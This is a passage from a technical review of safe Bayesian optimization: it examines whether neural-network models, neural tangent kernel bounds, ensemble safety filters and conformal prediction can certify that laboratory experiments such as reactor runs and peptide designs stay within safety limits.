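A poor certifier could be adequate for experiments with large predicted margins, but not for those at the edge of the safe set. Increasing the margin also reduces risk far more when calibration is good. Doubling it cuts the risk by a factor of more than 500 in the first row and about three in the last.

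Real extrapolation errors are often biased in one direction. In one run on the building data, the models all underestimated the average heating load at the untested level of glazing, which was 25.4 kWh/m². The tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at the highest level in the training data. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5, and the Gaussian process turned back towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9. If the safety rule set a maximum heating load, most of the misses could lead to false approvals near the limit. If the rule set a minimum, the same errors would make the certifier too cautious and cause hardly any false approvals, even though coverage would be the same.

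A published coverage figure for two-sided intervals doesn't show which of these cases applies. Researchers could also report the share of true values that fall below the lower bound and the share of approved experiments that turn out to be unsafe at a stated limit. Even those figures would describe test points that researchers chose by a fixed rule. They may not hold for a search like SafeOpt, which favours experiments near the edge of the safe set, where the risks in the table are highest.

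## Can a neural network's safety bound be proved or trusted during a search?

SafeOpt's theorem covers every experiment in a run, whereas the evidence on neural networks so far comes mostly from test data that researchers fixed in advance. Theorems about neural networks in a search also exist, for networks so wide that training barely changes any single weight, because such networks behave like Gaussian processes.

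### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Let h(x) be a network's prediction for experiment x, and let g(x) be the list of derivatives of that prediction with respect to the weights. Each entry of g(x) gives the change in the prediction if one weight moved slightly. When gradient descent fits a reading at x′, it moves the weights along g(x′), so the prediction at x changes in proportion to the inner product of g(x) and g(x′). Dividing by the width m, the number of units in each hidden layer, gives the neural tangent kernel:

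$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{m}\,\big\langle g(x),\, g(x')\big\rangle.$$

This kernel measures how strongly a reading at one experiment affects the prediction at another, much like the kernel of a Gaussian process. In a network of ordinary size, g changes as the weights change, so the kernel changes during training. The wider the network, the less each weight has to change to fit the same readings. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed, and the trained network's prediction matches the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with that kernel.

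Phan-Trong, Tran-The and Gupta (2023), in *NeuralBO*, used this correspondence to derive a confidence bound. Their method searches for the maximum of an unknown function and has no safety rule, but the bound applies equally well to a constraint function. It takes the derivatives g from the untrained network and computes

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{\lambda}{m}\, g(x)^{\top}\mathbf{U}^{-1} g(x), \qquad \mathbf{U} = \lambda\mathbf{I} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^{\top},$$

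where the sum runs over past experiments and λ is a small penalty on moving the weights. This is the variance of a linear regression on fixed features, as in the random-feature Gaussian processes of Parkinson and Wang. It doesn't depend on the readings either, only on where the experimenter took them.

For a constraint function q whose norm relative to the neural tangent kernel is at most B, the bound is

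$$|q(x)-h(x)| \le \nu\,\sigma(x) + \varepsilon(m), \qquad \nu = \sqrt{2}\,B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

R is the scale of the measurement noise, α sets the failure probability, and ε(m) is the extra error that arises because a real network has finite width. With B = 2, R = 0.1, λ near 1 and α = 0.05, ν is about 3.1. A certifier built on this bound would subtract νσ(x) + ε(m), instead of βσ(x), from the prediction.

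### How wide is wide enough?

One step of the proof requires the untrained network's kernel to be close to its infinite-width limit. For T experiments and a network with L layers of weights, this takes a width of at least

$$C\,T^6 L^6 \log(TL/\alpha),$$

where C is an unspecified constant. For 100 experiments and two layers, T⁶L⁶ is already 6.4 × 10¹³. The confidence bound itself depends on a longer and much stricter list of conditions. The table gives the width for each purpose if all unspecified constants equal 1, α is 0.05 and all inputs have the same length.

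| Purpose (100 experiments, two layers) | Width |
|---|---|
| Kernel close to its limit | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| All conditions for the confidence bound | about 10³⁹ |
| Extra error ε(m) below 0.1, or one degree in the reactor example | about 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Network in the NeuralBO experiments | 500 |

At a width of 500, the formula for ε(m) gives an error above 300,000, or three million degrees. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network of this size stays close to its kernel, so a certifier of this size is unproven. The network may well stay close in practice, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

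The bound also has a problem that a wider network wouldn't fix. Phan-Trong and colleagues assume that the measurement noise is independent of the chosen experiments. That would hold if the search always ran the experiment with the largest σ, since σ doesn't depend on the readings. But their search uses the readings to choose experiments, as any search for a high yield must. If a thermometer error makes one setting look safer than it is, a safe search will be more likely to run experiments near it. SafeOpt's β includes the information-gain term γ to allow for this kind of dependence, but ν has no such term.

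ν also does not depend on the number of candidates, although a safe search needs the bound to hold for all of them in every round. This problem is easier to fix. Dividing α by the number of candidates times the number of rounds raises ν from 3.1 to about 3.5 for a million candidates and 100 rounds. Even for all 10³⁹ peptides of 30 amino acids, ν would be only about 4.2, provided the noise were independent of the choices.

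### A norm limit that is harder to judge

The limit B has the same role as in SafeOpt, where engineers cannot derive it from what they know about their plant. A limit relative to the neural tangent kernel is even harder to interpret, and it can allow points very far from the data to be approved.

The network in NeuralBO consists of ReLU units without constant offsets, so doubling every input doubles the output. Every function with a finite norm under the network's kernel has the same property. The theory therefore implies that if a feed rate of 5 and a coolant flow of 3 give a margin of 2, a feed rate of 10 and a coolant flow of 6 give a margin of exactly 4, which a chemist would have no reason to believe.

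Adding a constant input of 1 to every experiment removes this restriction, because doubling the feed rate then no longer doubles the whole input. For one hidden layer, after rescaling, the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\;\frac{(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi + \tfrac{2}{3}\sin\varphi}{\pi},$$

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. Suppose the reactor's only setting is its feed rate u, so the input is (u, 1). The chemist takes one noise-free reading, a margin of 4 at u = 3, and assumes B = 2. Without noise, the infinitely wide network is simply a Gaussian process with this kernel, and β = B = 2 is valid.

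| Feed rate u | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 116.7 | 38.6 | 39.5 |

One reading is enough to certify every higher feed rate. With the squared-exponential kernel in the first section, the lower bound far from the data was −2 regardless of the reading. Here the prediction and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to u, so the certifier never starts rejecting them again. This is the same straight-line extrapolation seen earlier in ReLU networks, but here it follows from a theorem.

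The mathematics is correct, since no function with a norm of at most 2 can pass through this reading and become negative at a higher feed rate. If the coolant boils at u = 6 and the reactor overheats, the true norm was above 2. The reading does not reveal this, because the simplest function that fits it has a norm of only 1.3. To rule out such a false approval, a chemist would need to know how large a norm boiling coolant produces, which a heat balance does not provide.

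The best argument for replacing the Gaussian process was that a network can learn from data which changes to a peptide matter. These proofs also weaken that argument, because they apply to networks so wide that training leaves their features fixed and adjusts only how those features are weighted. The theorem doesn't cover the narrower networks that do learn features, and Phan-Trong and colleagues leave them to future work.

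### Bounds on total violation

The same three researchers, Phan Trong, Tran and Gupta, later added unknown constraints in *Black-box Optimization with Unknown Constraints via Overparameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Their method models the objective and every constraint with wide networks, then picks the experiment with the highest expected improvement within a region defined by lower confidence bounds on the constraints. They prove upper bounds on both the total loss in performance and the constraint violation. These bounds depend on the maximum information gain and are equivalent to those for Gaussian processes.

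Total violation usually means the sum of the amounts by which experiments break the limit:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\,-q(x_t)\big).$$

A bound on this sum doesn't determine how the violations are distributed. If V is at most 5 over 100 reactor runs, one run could overheat by 50 degrees, or 50 runs by one degree each. Neither this bound nor the cap on the share of violations shows a chemist whether the next run is safe. Some published bounds are weaker still, because they let a very safe run cancel out an unsafe one.

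Such a bound also improves slowly with more experiments. For the neural tangent kernel with d settings, γ grows roughly as T^(1−1/d), where T is the number of experiments, and the bound on NeuralBO's total loss in performance grows as √(Tγ). If total violation grows at the same rate, the average violation per experiment falls as T^(−1/(2d)). Halving that average would then take 16 times as many experiments with two settings and about a trillion times as many with 20.

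Phan Trong and colleagues describe their lower-bound rule as guaranteeing feasibility, which sounds like SafeOpt. But whether a lower bound is cautious depends on the sign of the constraint. Many optimization papers write the constraint as c(x) ≤ 0, where c = −q, instead of q(x) ≥ 0. The lower confidence bound of c is then −(μ + βσ), with μ the predicted margin, so requiring it to be at most zero means

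$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge 0.$$

This is the optimistic rule of HdSafeBO, which approves an experiment if it *might* be safe. A chemist who reads "lower confidence bound" in a paper's summary has to check the sign before using the method on a reactor. Here, the theorem bounds the sum of the violations, which fits an optimistic rule better, because there would be no violations to add up if every experiment had passed a valid pessimistic test.

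*Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions* (2022) presents CONFIG, a method with the same combination of features. It uses lower confidence bounds for both the objective and the constraints and comes with an upper bound on total violation. A lower bound is optimistic for an objective being minimized, so CONFIG probably treats its constraints optimistically too.

*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2023) presents COBALT, a Gaussian-process method that sorts experiments by their intervals for each constraint. Experiments with a lower bound above zero meet the constraint with high confidence, those with an upper bound below zero fail it with high confidence, and the rest are undecided. COBALT discards only the ones that fail. To learn a constraint, it runs the undecided experiment with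 the widest interval.

In the first reactor example, with its single reading of 2 at 5 ml/min, SafeOpt would stay between 4.17 and 5.83 ml/min. COBALT's rule for learning the constraint would pick the feed rate farthest from 5, where the model is most uncertain. This is an efficient way to find the boundary between safe and unsafe settings if a failed run wastes only time. *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (2025) notes that a constrained search may need to enter infeasible regions to learn where the boundary lies.

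Optimistic methods and SafeOpt can therefore use the same model and confidence intervals, and much of the same proof, but allow very different experiments. Replacing the Gaussian process in an optimistic method with a neural network makes the method more scalable but doesn't make it a safety certifier.

### How networks perform as search models

NeuralBO did well as a search method. Phan-Trong and colleagues compared it with six other methods, including three Gaussian-process methods with the squared-exponential kernel. They used three standard functions with 10, 20, 50 and 100 inputs, with 2,000 evaluations per run and ten runs each. After correction for multiple tests, NeuralBO reached significantly better values in 65 of the 72 comparisons. It also found the best solution to a robot-pushing problem with 14 settings, but only after 5,000 evaluations, many more than most laboratories could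 run.

Phan-Trong and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for the multiplier ν in these tests, rather than deriving it from the theorem. A poor value slows an ordinary search, and the user can try another. But in a safe search, ν = 0.1 would subtract almost nothing from the predicted margin, and the user might discover this only through an accident.

Li and colleagues, whose work on BNN priors came up earlier, made a broader comparison without favouring a method of their own. They compared standard Gaussian processes, deep ensembles, deep kernel learning, linearized Laplace approximations, BNNs fitted by HMC or a variant that needs less computation, and infinitely wide BNNs. Infinitely wide BNNs are also Gaussian processes, but their kernel differs slightly from the neural tangent kernel. It is the covariance between the outputs of a random network, without gradient descent.

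Li and colleagues found that no model was best on every problem. On the synthetic benchmarks, which they repeated ten times, HMC performed about as well as the Gaussian process, doing slightly worse on two problems and better on a 10-dimensional one. Deep ensembles consistently did worse than the other models, and on some problems they stopped improving well below the best values. Infinitely wide networks were slightly behind ordinary Gaussian processes on these mostly low-dimensional benchmarks, but Li and colleagues found them particularly promising in high dimensions.

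They conclude that high-dimensional search benefits from the way a network's architecture measures similarity, and that this strong prior helps more than learning features from the few readings available. This gives some support to Gaussian processes with better kernels and weakens the case for training a network from scratch on a hundred experiments. A network pretrained on a large collection of related molecules could still have an advantage.

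None of these tests had a safety constraint, and the search rule was nearly blind to the errors that matter for safety. Li and colleagues chose experiments by expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(x)-f_{\text{best}})\big],$$

where the average is over the model's predictions for x and f_best is the best value so far. Predictions below f_best all count as zero, however far below they are. A model could therefore be badly wrong about how low a value might fall and still choose good experiments.

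The poor search results for ensembles indirectly suggest that their safety bounds may be unreliable. If an ensemble's members agree too much in untested regions, it predicts little chance of improvement there and the search stops exploring. The same agreement would make a certifier's lower bounds too high. Li and colleagues call the poor results surprising and don't establish that excessive agreement caused them. For infinitely wide networks, good search results are even weaker evidence about safety, because a model can find high yields quickly while its lower bounds, as in the table above, certify every feed rate beyond one reading.

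### Ensembles at the edge of the safe set

The best experiment is often close to the safety limit, because a hotter or more concentrated reaction tends to give a higher yield until it becomes unsafe. A search that stays well inside the safe set may miss the best experiment. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) uses a deep ensemble to model the boundary between feasible and infeasible experiments.

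The ensemble is a classifier trained on whether each experiment met the constraint. For a problem with d settings, each member has 64⌊log₂ d⌋ units per hidden layer. With the 36 settings of the twelve-step protocol, each member has 320 units per layer and about 218,000 weights, far more than the number of experiments in most laboratory searches.

A classifier doesn't need a measured margin, which helps when a synthesis either works or fails. If the laboratory can measure a margin, the classifier discards much of that information. For example, a reactor run that peaks one degree below the limit and one that peaks 50 degrees below it both count as successes, even though a chemist deciding how much further to raise the temperature would treat them very differently.

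A classifier also has difficulty starting from a seed set. If all past experiments were safe, a network can fit the data perfectly by predicting "safe" everywhere. It can learn where the boundary is only from experiments that fail or from assumptions that the user builds in. A model of the margin can at least detect that the temperature is getting closer to the limit.

The ensemble uses no regularization, so its members can still disagree about a solvent that none of the past runs contained. But how much they disagree depends on the size of their random starting weights, which programmers normally choose to make training work well rather than to represent a chemist's uncertainty.

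### A safety filter for robots

Control engineers have gone further in using ensembles to approve or reject individual actions. A predictive safety filter sits between a learning agent and a machine. When the agent proposes an action, the filter uses a model to predict the possible outcomes over the next several steps. If any of them breaks a limit, the filter replaces the action with the closest one it can approve.

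In Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, the model is an ensemble whose members each predict the machine's next state and its random variation. Their filter, UPSi, has two tests. All the predicted states must satisfy the limits, and they must lie in a "certain set" where the ensemble's members agree. For a single predicted quantity, the measure of agreement is

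$$G = \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance}+\text{disagreement variance}},$$

and an action counts as certain if G is at least a threshold ξ. Where there are several quantities, UPSi averages G over them.

The second test can catch false approvals of the kind ensembles tend to make. In the earlier five-network example, the noise variance was 0.01 and the disagreement variance 0.02 at ten units beyond the data. G is only 0.33 there, although the run passed the lower-bound test. With ξ = 0.5, the certifier would reject everything more than about seven units beyond the data, and with ξ = 0.9, everything more than 2.4 units beyond it. A large predicted margin doesn't help an experiment pass this test, because the formula doesn't include the margin.

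But G compares the networks' disagreement with the noise, which can be misleading in a laboratory. If the noise variance were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same five networks would count as certain up to 22 units with ξ = 0.5, so a noisier thermometer would make the certifier approve more distant experiments. In UPSi, the noise is real variation in the machine's behaviour, and the predicted range of outcomes widens with it, so the first test partly compensates. Thermometer error doesn't affect how hot the reactor gets, so a laboratory version would need an absolute limit on disagreement.

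Averaging G across variables can also hide high uncertainty in one of them. A drone in the tests had 12 state variables. If G were 1 for 11 of them and 0 for the last, the average would be 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. For a reactor with several safety margins, it would be safer to require each one to pass separately. For the graph networks that Vieira and colleagues tested, G would be close to 1 almost everywhere because disagreement was small compared with noise.

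Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that UPSi's predicted range contains every state the machine can reach. The proof assumes that, inside the certain set, the ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias and its noise estimates aren't too small. It also requires known bounds on how sharply the machine's behaviour can change. Under further assumptions, including a controller that is safe at the start, they prove that the filter can always find another safe action, so the machine stays within its limits indefinitely.

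The most important assumption for a certifier is the one about bias, which is effectively that the ensemble members are right where they agree. The theorem correctly describes how prediction errors build up over several steps, but it relies on this assumption without proving it, and the shifted-data tests showed the assumption to be unreliable. Frauenknecht and colleagues had validated it in earlier work on control problems. Validation is easier with robots, because a simulated robot can supply thousands of readings and the filter keeps it near states it has often visited.

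They tested the prediction step on a simulated cart that balances a pole. In 100,000 simulations, the states consistently stayed inside the predicted range. They supplied the correct limits on the system's behaviour and assumed that the model was inside its certain set, so the test confirms the calculation but does not check that assumption.

They then let agents learn three simulated tasks under the filter: a pendulum, the cart and the drone, which has four controls. Over eight runs per task, UPSi substantially reduced constraint violations compared with an earlier ensemble filter that had no certainty test, and the agents performed about as well as they did without a filter. The improvement over the earlier filter was greater for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum, which has only two state variables. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that a planner finds more ways to exploit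 a model's errors in higher dimensions, and that the certainty test blocks them.

This is the best evidence here that ensemble disagreement can prevent unsafe actions during a search. It isn't evidence for the theorem, because the tested version used a simpler calculation that breaks the formal guarantee. When the filter found no action that met all the conditions, it used a backup plan and relaxed constraints. A robot can often switch to a safe manoeuvre a fraction of a second later, but a chemist who has already mixed the reagents may have no safe action left.

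### Can an ensemble check its own designs?

Design methods for molecules and sequences can use disagreement as a penalty. Instead of refusing uncertain candidates, the search maximizes

$$\text{predicted quality} - \lambda \times \text{disagreement}.$$

Penalizing disagreement should keep the designs near the training data. But the search selects for low disagreement, so the final candidates will usually show it whether or not the penalty works as intended. Their low disagreement therefore doesn't confirm that they stayed near the data.

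A small ensemble makes this problem worse. Suppose that a very large collection of trained networks would give roughly Gaussian predictions for an unfamiliar peptide, with standard deviation s. The predictions of a five-member ensemble would then have a standard deviation below s/5 about 0.5 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 unfamiliar peptides, about 47 would on average look at least five times as certain as they should, and a search that rewards agreement will tend to find them. UPSi selects less strongly for such errors, because it looks for the action closest to the agent's proposal instead of the one with the best score.

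Training a second ensemble from new random starts, and using it only to check the final designs, would expose most of these chance agreements but not mistakes that all the networks share. If every past assay used the same cell type, or if every network learned to ignore the one position in the peptide that determines toxicity, the new networks would make the same mistakes as the old ones.

A better check uses a measure that the search didn't optimize and the networks didn't learn. For peptides, the simplest is the number of amino acids that differ from the nearest tested peptide. For lab protocols, a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel provides a similar check. These checks can show that a design is far from the data even when the networks largely agree, but they can't show that a nearby design is safe, since a single amino acid swap may be enough to make a peptide toxic. To establish safety,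 the laboratory needs to test the designs themselves, starting with small quantities or under containment so that a false approval does little harm.

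## Can conformal prediction certify designs that a model has chosen?

The certifiers discussed so far need either a σ of about the right size or a defensible limit on q. Conformal prediction needs neither, because it sets the safety margin from the model's errors on experiments outside its training data. Its guarantee holds even for a badly overconfident ensemble, but only if new experiments come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the margin. Searching for better experiments means deliberately choosing ones that differ from those.

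### A lower bound from 19 runs

In split conformal prediction, the chemist trains the model on one part of the data and keeps the rest for calibration. Suppose the calibration set has 19 reactor runs. For each one, the chemist subtracts the measured margin z from the predicted margin:

$$s_i = \mu(x_i) - z_i.$$

A positive score means that the model overestimated the margin, and only an overestimate can cause a false approval. The 19 scores, in degrees and in ascending order, are −9, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 15.

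Suppose the bound may fail at most 10 per cent of the time, so α = 0.1. With n calibration runs, the chemist takes the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The 18th score is 11, so the lower bound for a new run is its predicted margin minus 11 degrees. A run with a predicted margin of 14 degrees passes with 3 to spare, and a run with a predicted margin of 9 fails.

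The proof assumes that the 20 runs (19 old, one new) are exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Random draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. With probability 18/20 its rank is 18 or lower, and in that case the model has overestimated the margin by at most 11 degrees. The proof applies to any model, however inaccurate.

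A stricter bound requires more data. At 95 per cent the chemist has to subtract the largest score, 15. At 99 per cent the formula requires the 20th smallest score, but there are only 19, so the only valid lower bound is minus infinity and the certifier rejects every design. A failure rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 calibration runs.

This bound subtracts 11 degrees from every prediction, whether the run is familiar or strange. The chemist can instead divide each score by the model's σ. The rule then becomes the usual μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0, with β equal to the 18th smallest of these ratios, so the calibration runs determine β. The guarantee still holds if σ is poor, but the intervals become less useful. If an ensemble's σ is far too small for a few strange runs, β may barely change, and the bound will fail on those runs.

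### Ninety per cent of what?

The 90 per cent is an average over the calibration runs that the chemist might have collected and the new runs that might come up. With only 19 calibration runs, about 8 per cent of calibration sets give a bound that holds for less than 80 per cent of new runs.

A bigger problem is that coverage is averaged over new runs, so it doesn't show which runs the bound fails on. If 10 per cent of proposed runs use a more reactive solvent, the bound could fail on every one of them and still have the promised coverage.

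Statisticians call the average version "marginal coverage" and a guarantee for one particular candidate "conditional coverage". Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, cite work by Vovk and by Foygel Barber and colleagues to point out that conditional coverage is impossible without strong assumptions about how the measured property depends on the input. For example, if a reactor's feed rate can vary continuously, past runs will almost never include a rate of exactly 6.2 ml/min, so the data would look the same if the reactor overheated only at that rate. A bound that has to hold at that rate for every conceivable reactor can therefore only be minus infinity.

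SafeOpt assumes a limit on the function's norm, and LoSBO assumes a limit on its slope. These are strong assumptions because they rule out a sudden spike at 6.2 ml/min. A chemist who accepts either one can judge whether an individual run is safe. Conformal prediction needs neither assumption, but its guarantee holds only on average across runs.

### How a search breaks the guarantee

Even conformal prediction's average coverage guarantee fails once a model chooses the experiments. A search favours candidates with high predictions, and a prediction can be high because the candidate is good or because the model overestimates it. The chosen designs therefore tend to include more overestimated candidates than the calibration runs. They also tend to lie farther from the training data, where errors are larger.

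Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, called this situation feedback covariate shift. In their definition, the past experiments are independent draws from a distribution p(x). The resulting data set D determines a new distribution p_D(x), from which the next experiment is drawn, while the distribution of readings at any given x stays the same. This last condition is reasonable for a reactor, because its physics doesn't depend on who proposed the run, but it fails if the thermometer drifts or a new batch of cells responds differently.

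In ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution does not depend on the data, as when a factory moves to a warmer country. Under feedback, one different reading could have led the search to a different design. A laboratory with plenty of data can avoid this complication by splitting the data into training and calibration runs and letting only the training runs influence the design. The calibration runs are then independent of the design, and the theory for ordinary covariate shift applies.

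### Giving some runs more weight

Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 how to restore coverage under ordinary covariate shift, in a theorem that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates. Each calibration run gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{design}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)},$$

so runs that resemble the designs count for more.

Suppose 80 per cent of ordinary reactor runs are cool and 20 per cent are hot, and the search reverses these proportions because hot runs give a higher yield. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a cool run and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a hot one. Of the 19 calibration runs, 15 were cool. The four hot runs had scores of 4, 8, 11 and 15.

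The new run is added to the list with its own weight and a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown. The chemist then subtracts the smallest score that has at least 90 per cent of the total weight at or below it. For a cool design, this raises the deduction from 11 degrees to 15. For a hot design, the new run has a weight of 4 out of 23.75, or 17 per cent. The known scores make up the other 83 per cent, short of the required 90, so no finite deduction is enough and the certifier rejects every hot design, however large its predicted margin. With nine hot calibration runs instead of four, it could give a finite bound.

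Uneven weights make the data less informative. A standard measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is about 6 for the 19 reactor runs. The loss grows quickly with dimension. Suppose that each setting of past protocols had a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the search shifts the average of every setting by half a standard deviation. With d independent settings, the effective sample size is then roughly n·exp(−d/4). A set of 10,000 calibration runs would be worth about 7,800 runs with one setting, 67 with 20 settings, and about one with the 36 settings of the twelve-step protocol.

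In the extreme case, the calibration distribution could never have produced the design, for example because the run uses a solvent that no past protocol allowed. Its likelihood ratio then has a zero denominator, so the design carries all the weight and its interval is infinite. The theorem excludes such designs by assumption. In practice the certifier has to refuse to certify them, as the weighted method often did in the engineering tests, because the method makes no assumption about q that could make up for the missing data.

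Unlike an ordinary network, a weighted conformal certifier therefore refuses experiments far outside the data, even when the underlying network is confident. But the refusal is only as reliable as the likelihood ratio that produces it. Fannjiang and Listgarten warn that estimates of this ratio become very unstable as the two distributions grow more different, especially for protein sequences. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the little practical use of conformal methods for shifted data to the same difficulty, and mentions sequence design as an example. Feature collapse can also return if a network estimates the ratio from learned features. If those features omit the solvent, the new run would get an ordinary weight and a finite interval.

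### A theorem for one round of design

Splitting is wasteful for a laboratory with a hundred experiments. Fannjiang and colleagues extended full conformal prediction, which uses every experiment for both training and calibration, to feedback covariate shift. To decide whether y is a plausible reading for the design x, their method pretends that the laboratory has already measured it. It adds the pair (x, y) to the data, leaves out each past experiment in turn, retrains the model on the rest and computes the score of the experiment left out. The weight of experiment i is proportional to

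$$\frac{p_{D_i}(x_i)}{p(x_i)},$$

where Dᵢ is the data set without experiment i but with (x, y) in its place. The numerator measures how readily the search would have proposed experiment i if that experiment and the design had swapped roles. The value y stays in the prediction set if the design's own score is no higher than the weighted 90 per cent quantile.

Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting set contains the true reading with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any number of past experiments and for any model and search rule that don't depend on the order of those experiments, provided the search only selects designs that p(x) could have produced.

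The user has to know both the training distribution, p(x), and the design distribution. A laboratory often knows p(x), for instance if it made its library by random mutation, but there is no formula for p(x) when the training data combine old assays, natural relatives and earlier designs. The design distribution is known exactly if the search samples from an explicit formula. If the search improves candidates step by step, the user can only estimate the design distribution by simulating the search many times.

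For a conformal guarantee to be useful, the search must also choose designs at random, with some chance of proposing experiments like those the laboratory has already run. SafeOpt always runs the experiment with the widest interval, which puts all the probability on a single x. A past experiment then gets no weight unless the search would have chosen that exact experiment, so the conformal interval is nearly always infinite.

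Computation is a further obstacle for neural networks, because the method needs a separate model for every combination of past experiment and possible y. In the tests below, 96 training proteins and 111 values of y would require 97 × 111 = 10,767 models for one design. Linear (ridge) regression and Gaussian processes need only 97, because their predictions change linearly with y, so a formula can replace the retraining. Neural networks have no such formula, so a user would normally go back to splitting.

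### Tests on proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues used a data set on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so the true value of every possible design was available. In each trial, Fannjiang and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 random variants and drew one design with probability proportional to

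$$\exp\big(\lambda \times \text{predicted brightness}\big).$$

At λ = 0, every variant is equally likely. At λ = 6, a variant is 20 times as likely as one whose predicted brightness is 0.5 units lower.

For blue fluorescence, coverage measured over 2,000 trials per setting was at most 92.4 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. They could still be useless for a certifier. At λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals contained the whole range of brightness in the data set. A safety rule based on their lower ends would have rejected those designs because the model's predictions for them were too uncertain.

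In a larger test, Fannjiang and colleagues used a neural network to predict how well variants of a protein shell that carries gene therapies package their genetic payload. They split a dataset of more than 8.5 million measured variants and calibrated on 10,000 of them. Coverage was very close to 90 per cent for every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17 per cent were at λ = 7. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) repeats this design task with three other conformal methods. All three covered too few true values when unweighted. Adding weights brought their coverage close to 90 per cent or slightly above.

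The best coverage results for a network's designs so far in this comparison came from small search spaces. The first data set had two options at each of 13 positions. In the second, only seven amino acids varied, and the measured variants densely covered the possibilities. A peptide with 30 free positions would make the weights far more uneven. The tests also checked two-sided coverage, whereas a certifier would use the signed score from the reactor example.

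### More than one round

The theorem of Fannjiang and colleagues covers the first batch of designs. Once the laboratory adds those designs to its data, the past experiments are no longer independent draws from p(x), so the proof doesn't apply to the second batch.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, removed this limit in theory. Suppose somebody shuffles the records of all experiments, including the newest, so that nobody can tell which came last. The correct weight of experiment i is the probability that it was the last one:

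$$w_i = \frac{\sum_{\pi:\,\pi(n+1)=i} f(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n+1)})}{\sum_{\pi} f(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n+1)})}.$$

Each z is an experiment and its reading, π runs over all possible orders, and f is the probability density of the data in a given order. If all orders are equally likely, every weight is 1/(n+1), as in the reactor example. If the search tends to propose hotter runs as it learns, orders that end with a hot run are more probable, so hot runs get more weight. Prinster and colleagues prove that these weights give valid coverage for any joint density f.

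The sum is too long to compute in practice. With 32 initial experiments and ten rounds of design, there are 42! ≈ 10⁵¹ orders. The user also needs f, which includes the unknown law of the readings. In a design search, this law doesn't change, so it cancels from the fraction and leaves only the search's own probabilities, which the laboratory controls. The initial experiments are also interchangeable, which reduces the sum to about 33 × 34 × … × 42 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ terms. Prinster and colleagues then keep only the factors for the last few rounds. With three rounds, about 69,000 terms remain, but the result is an approximation, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

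The approximation worked well on the fluorescent proteins. With ridge regression, 32 initial proteins and λ = 8, the version that looks back two rounds kept coverage above 90 per cent in all five rounds. Fannjiang and colleagues' one-round method fell below the target in rounds two to four. With a small neural network, 32 proteins each for training and calibration and λ = 5, looking back three or four rounds maintained coverage for ten rounds, while the simpler methods failed. Some of the network's intervals were infinite, which Prinster and colleagues took as a sign that the search was too aggressive.

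An interval becomes infinite when the new experiment's share of the total weight exceeds α, so they capped the probability of proposing any experiment at a level that keeps this share below α. In the reactor example, such a cap would lower the share of hot runs among the proposals from 80 to about 43 per cent. The cap rises as calibration data accumulate, so the search can move faster, much as SafeOpt expands its safe set. In tests with a Gaussian process on four data sets, the cap prevented infinite intervals over 70 rounds without reducing coverage, though the model sometimes improved more slowly at first. A certifier would still have to check the interval's lower bound, because an experiment with a finite interval can be unsafe.

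Coverage also doesn't measure how badly a bound fails. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a bounded loss, which could be larger for a run that is 50 degrees too hot than for a run that is one degree too hot. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that such guarantees don't carry over directly to a search that updates its rule after every round, because each update depends on past observations and determines what data come next.

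### Conformal intervals inside the search

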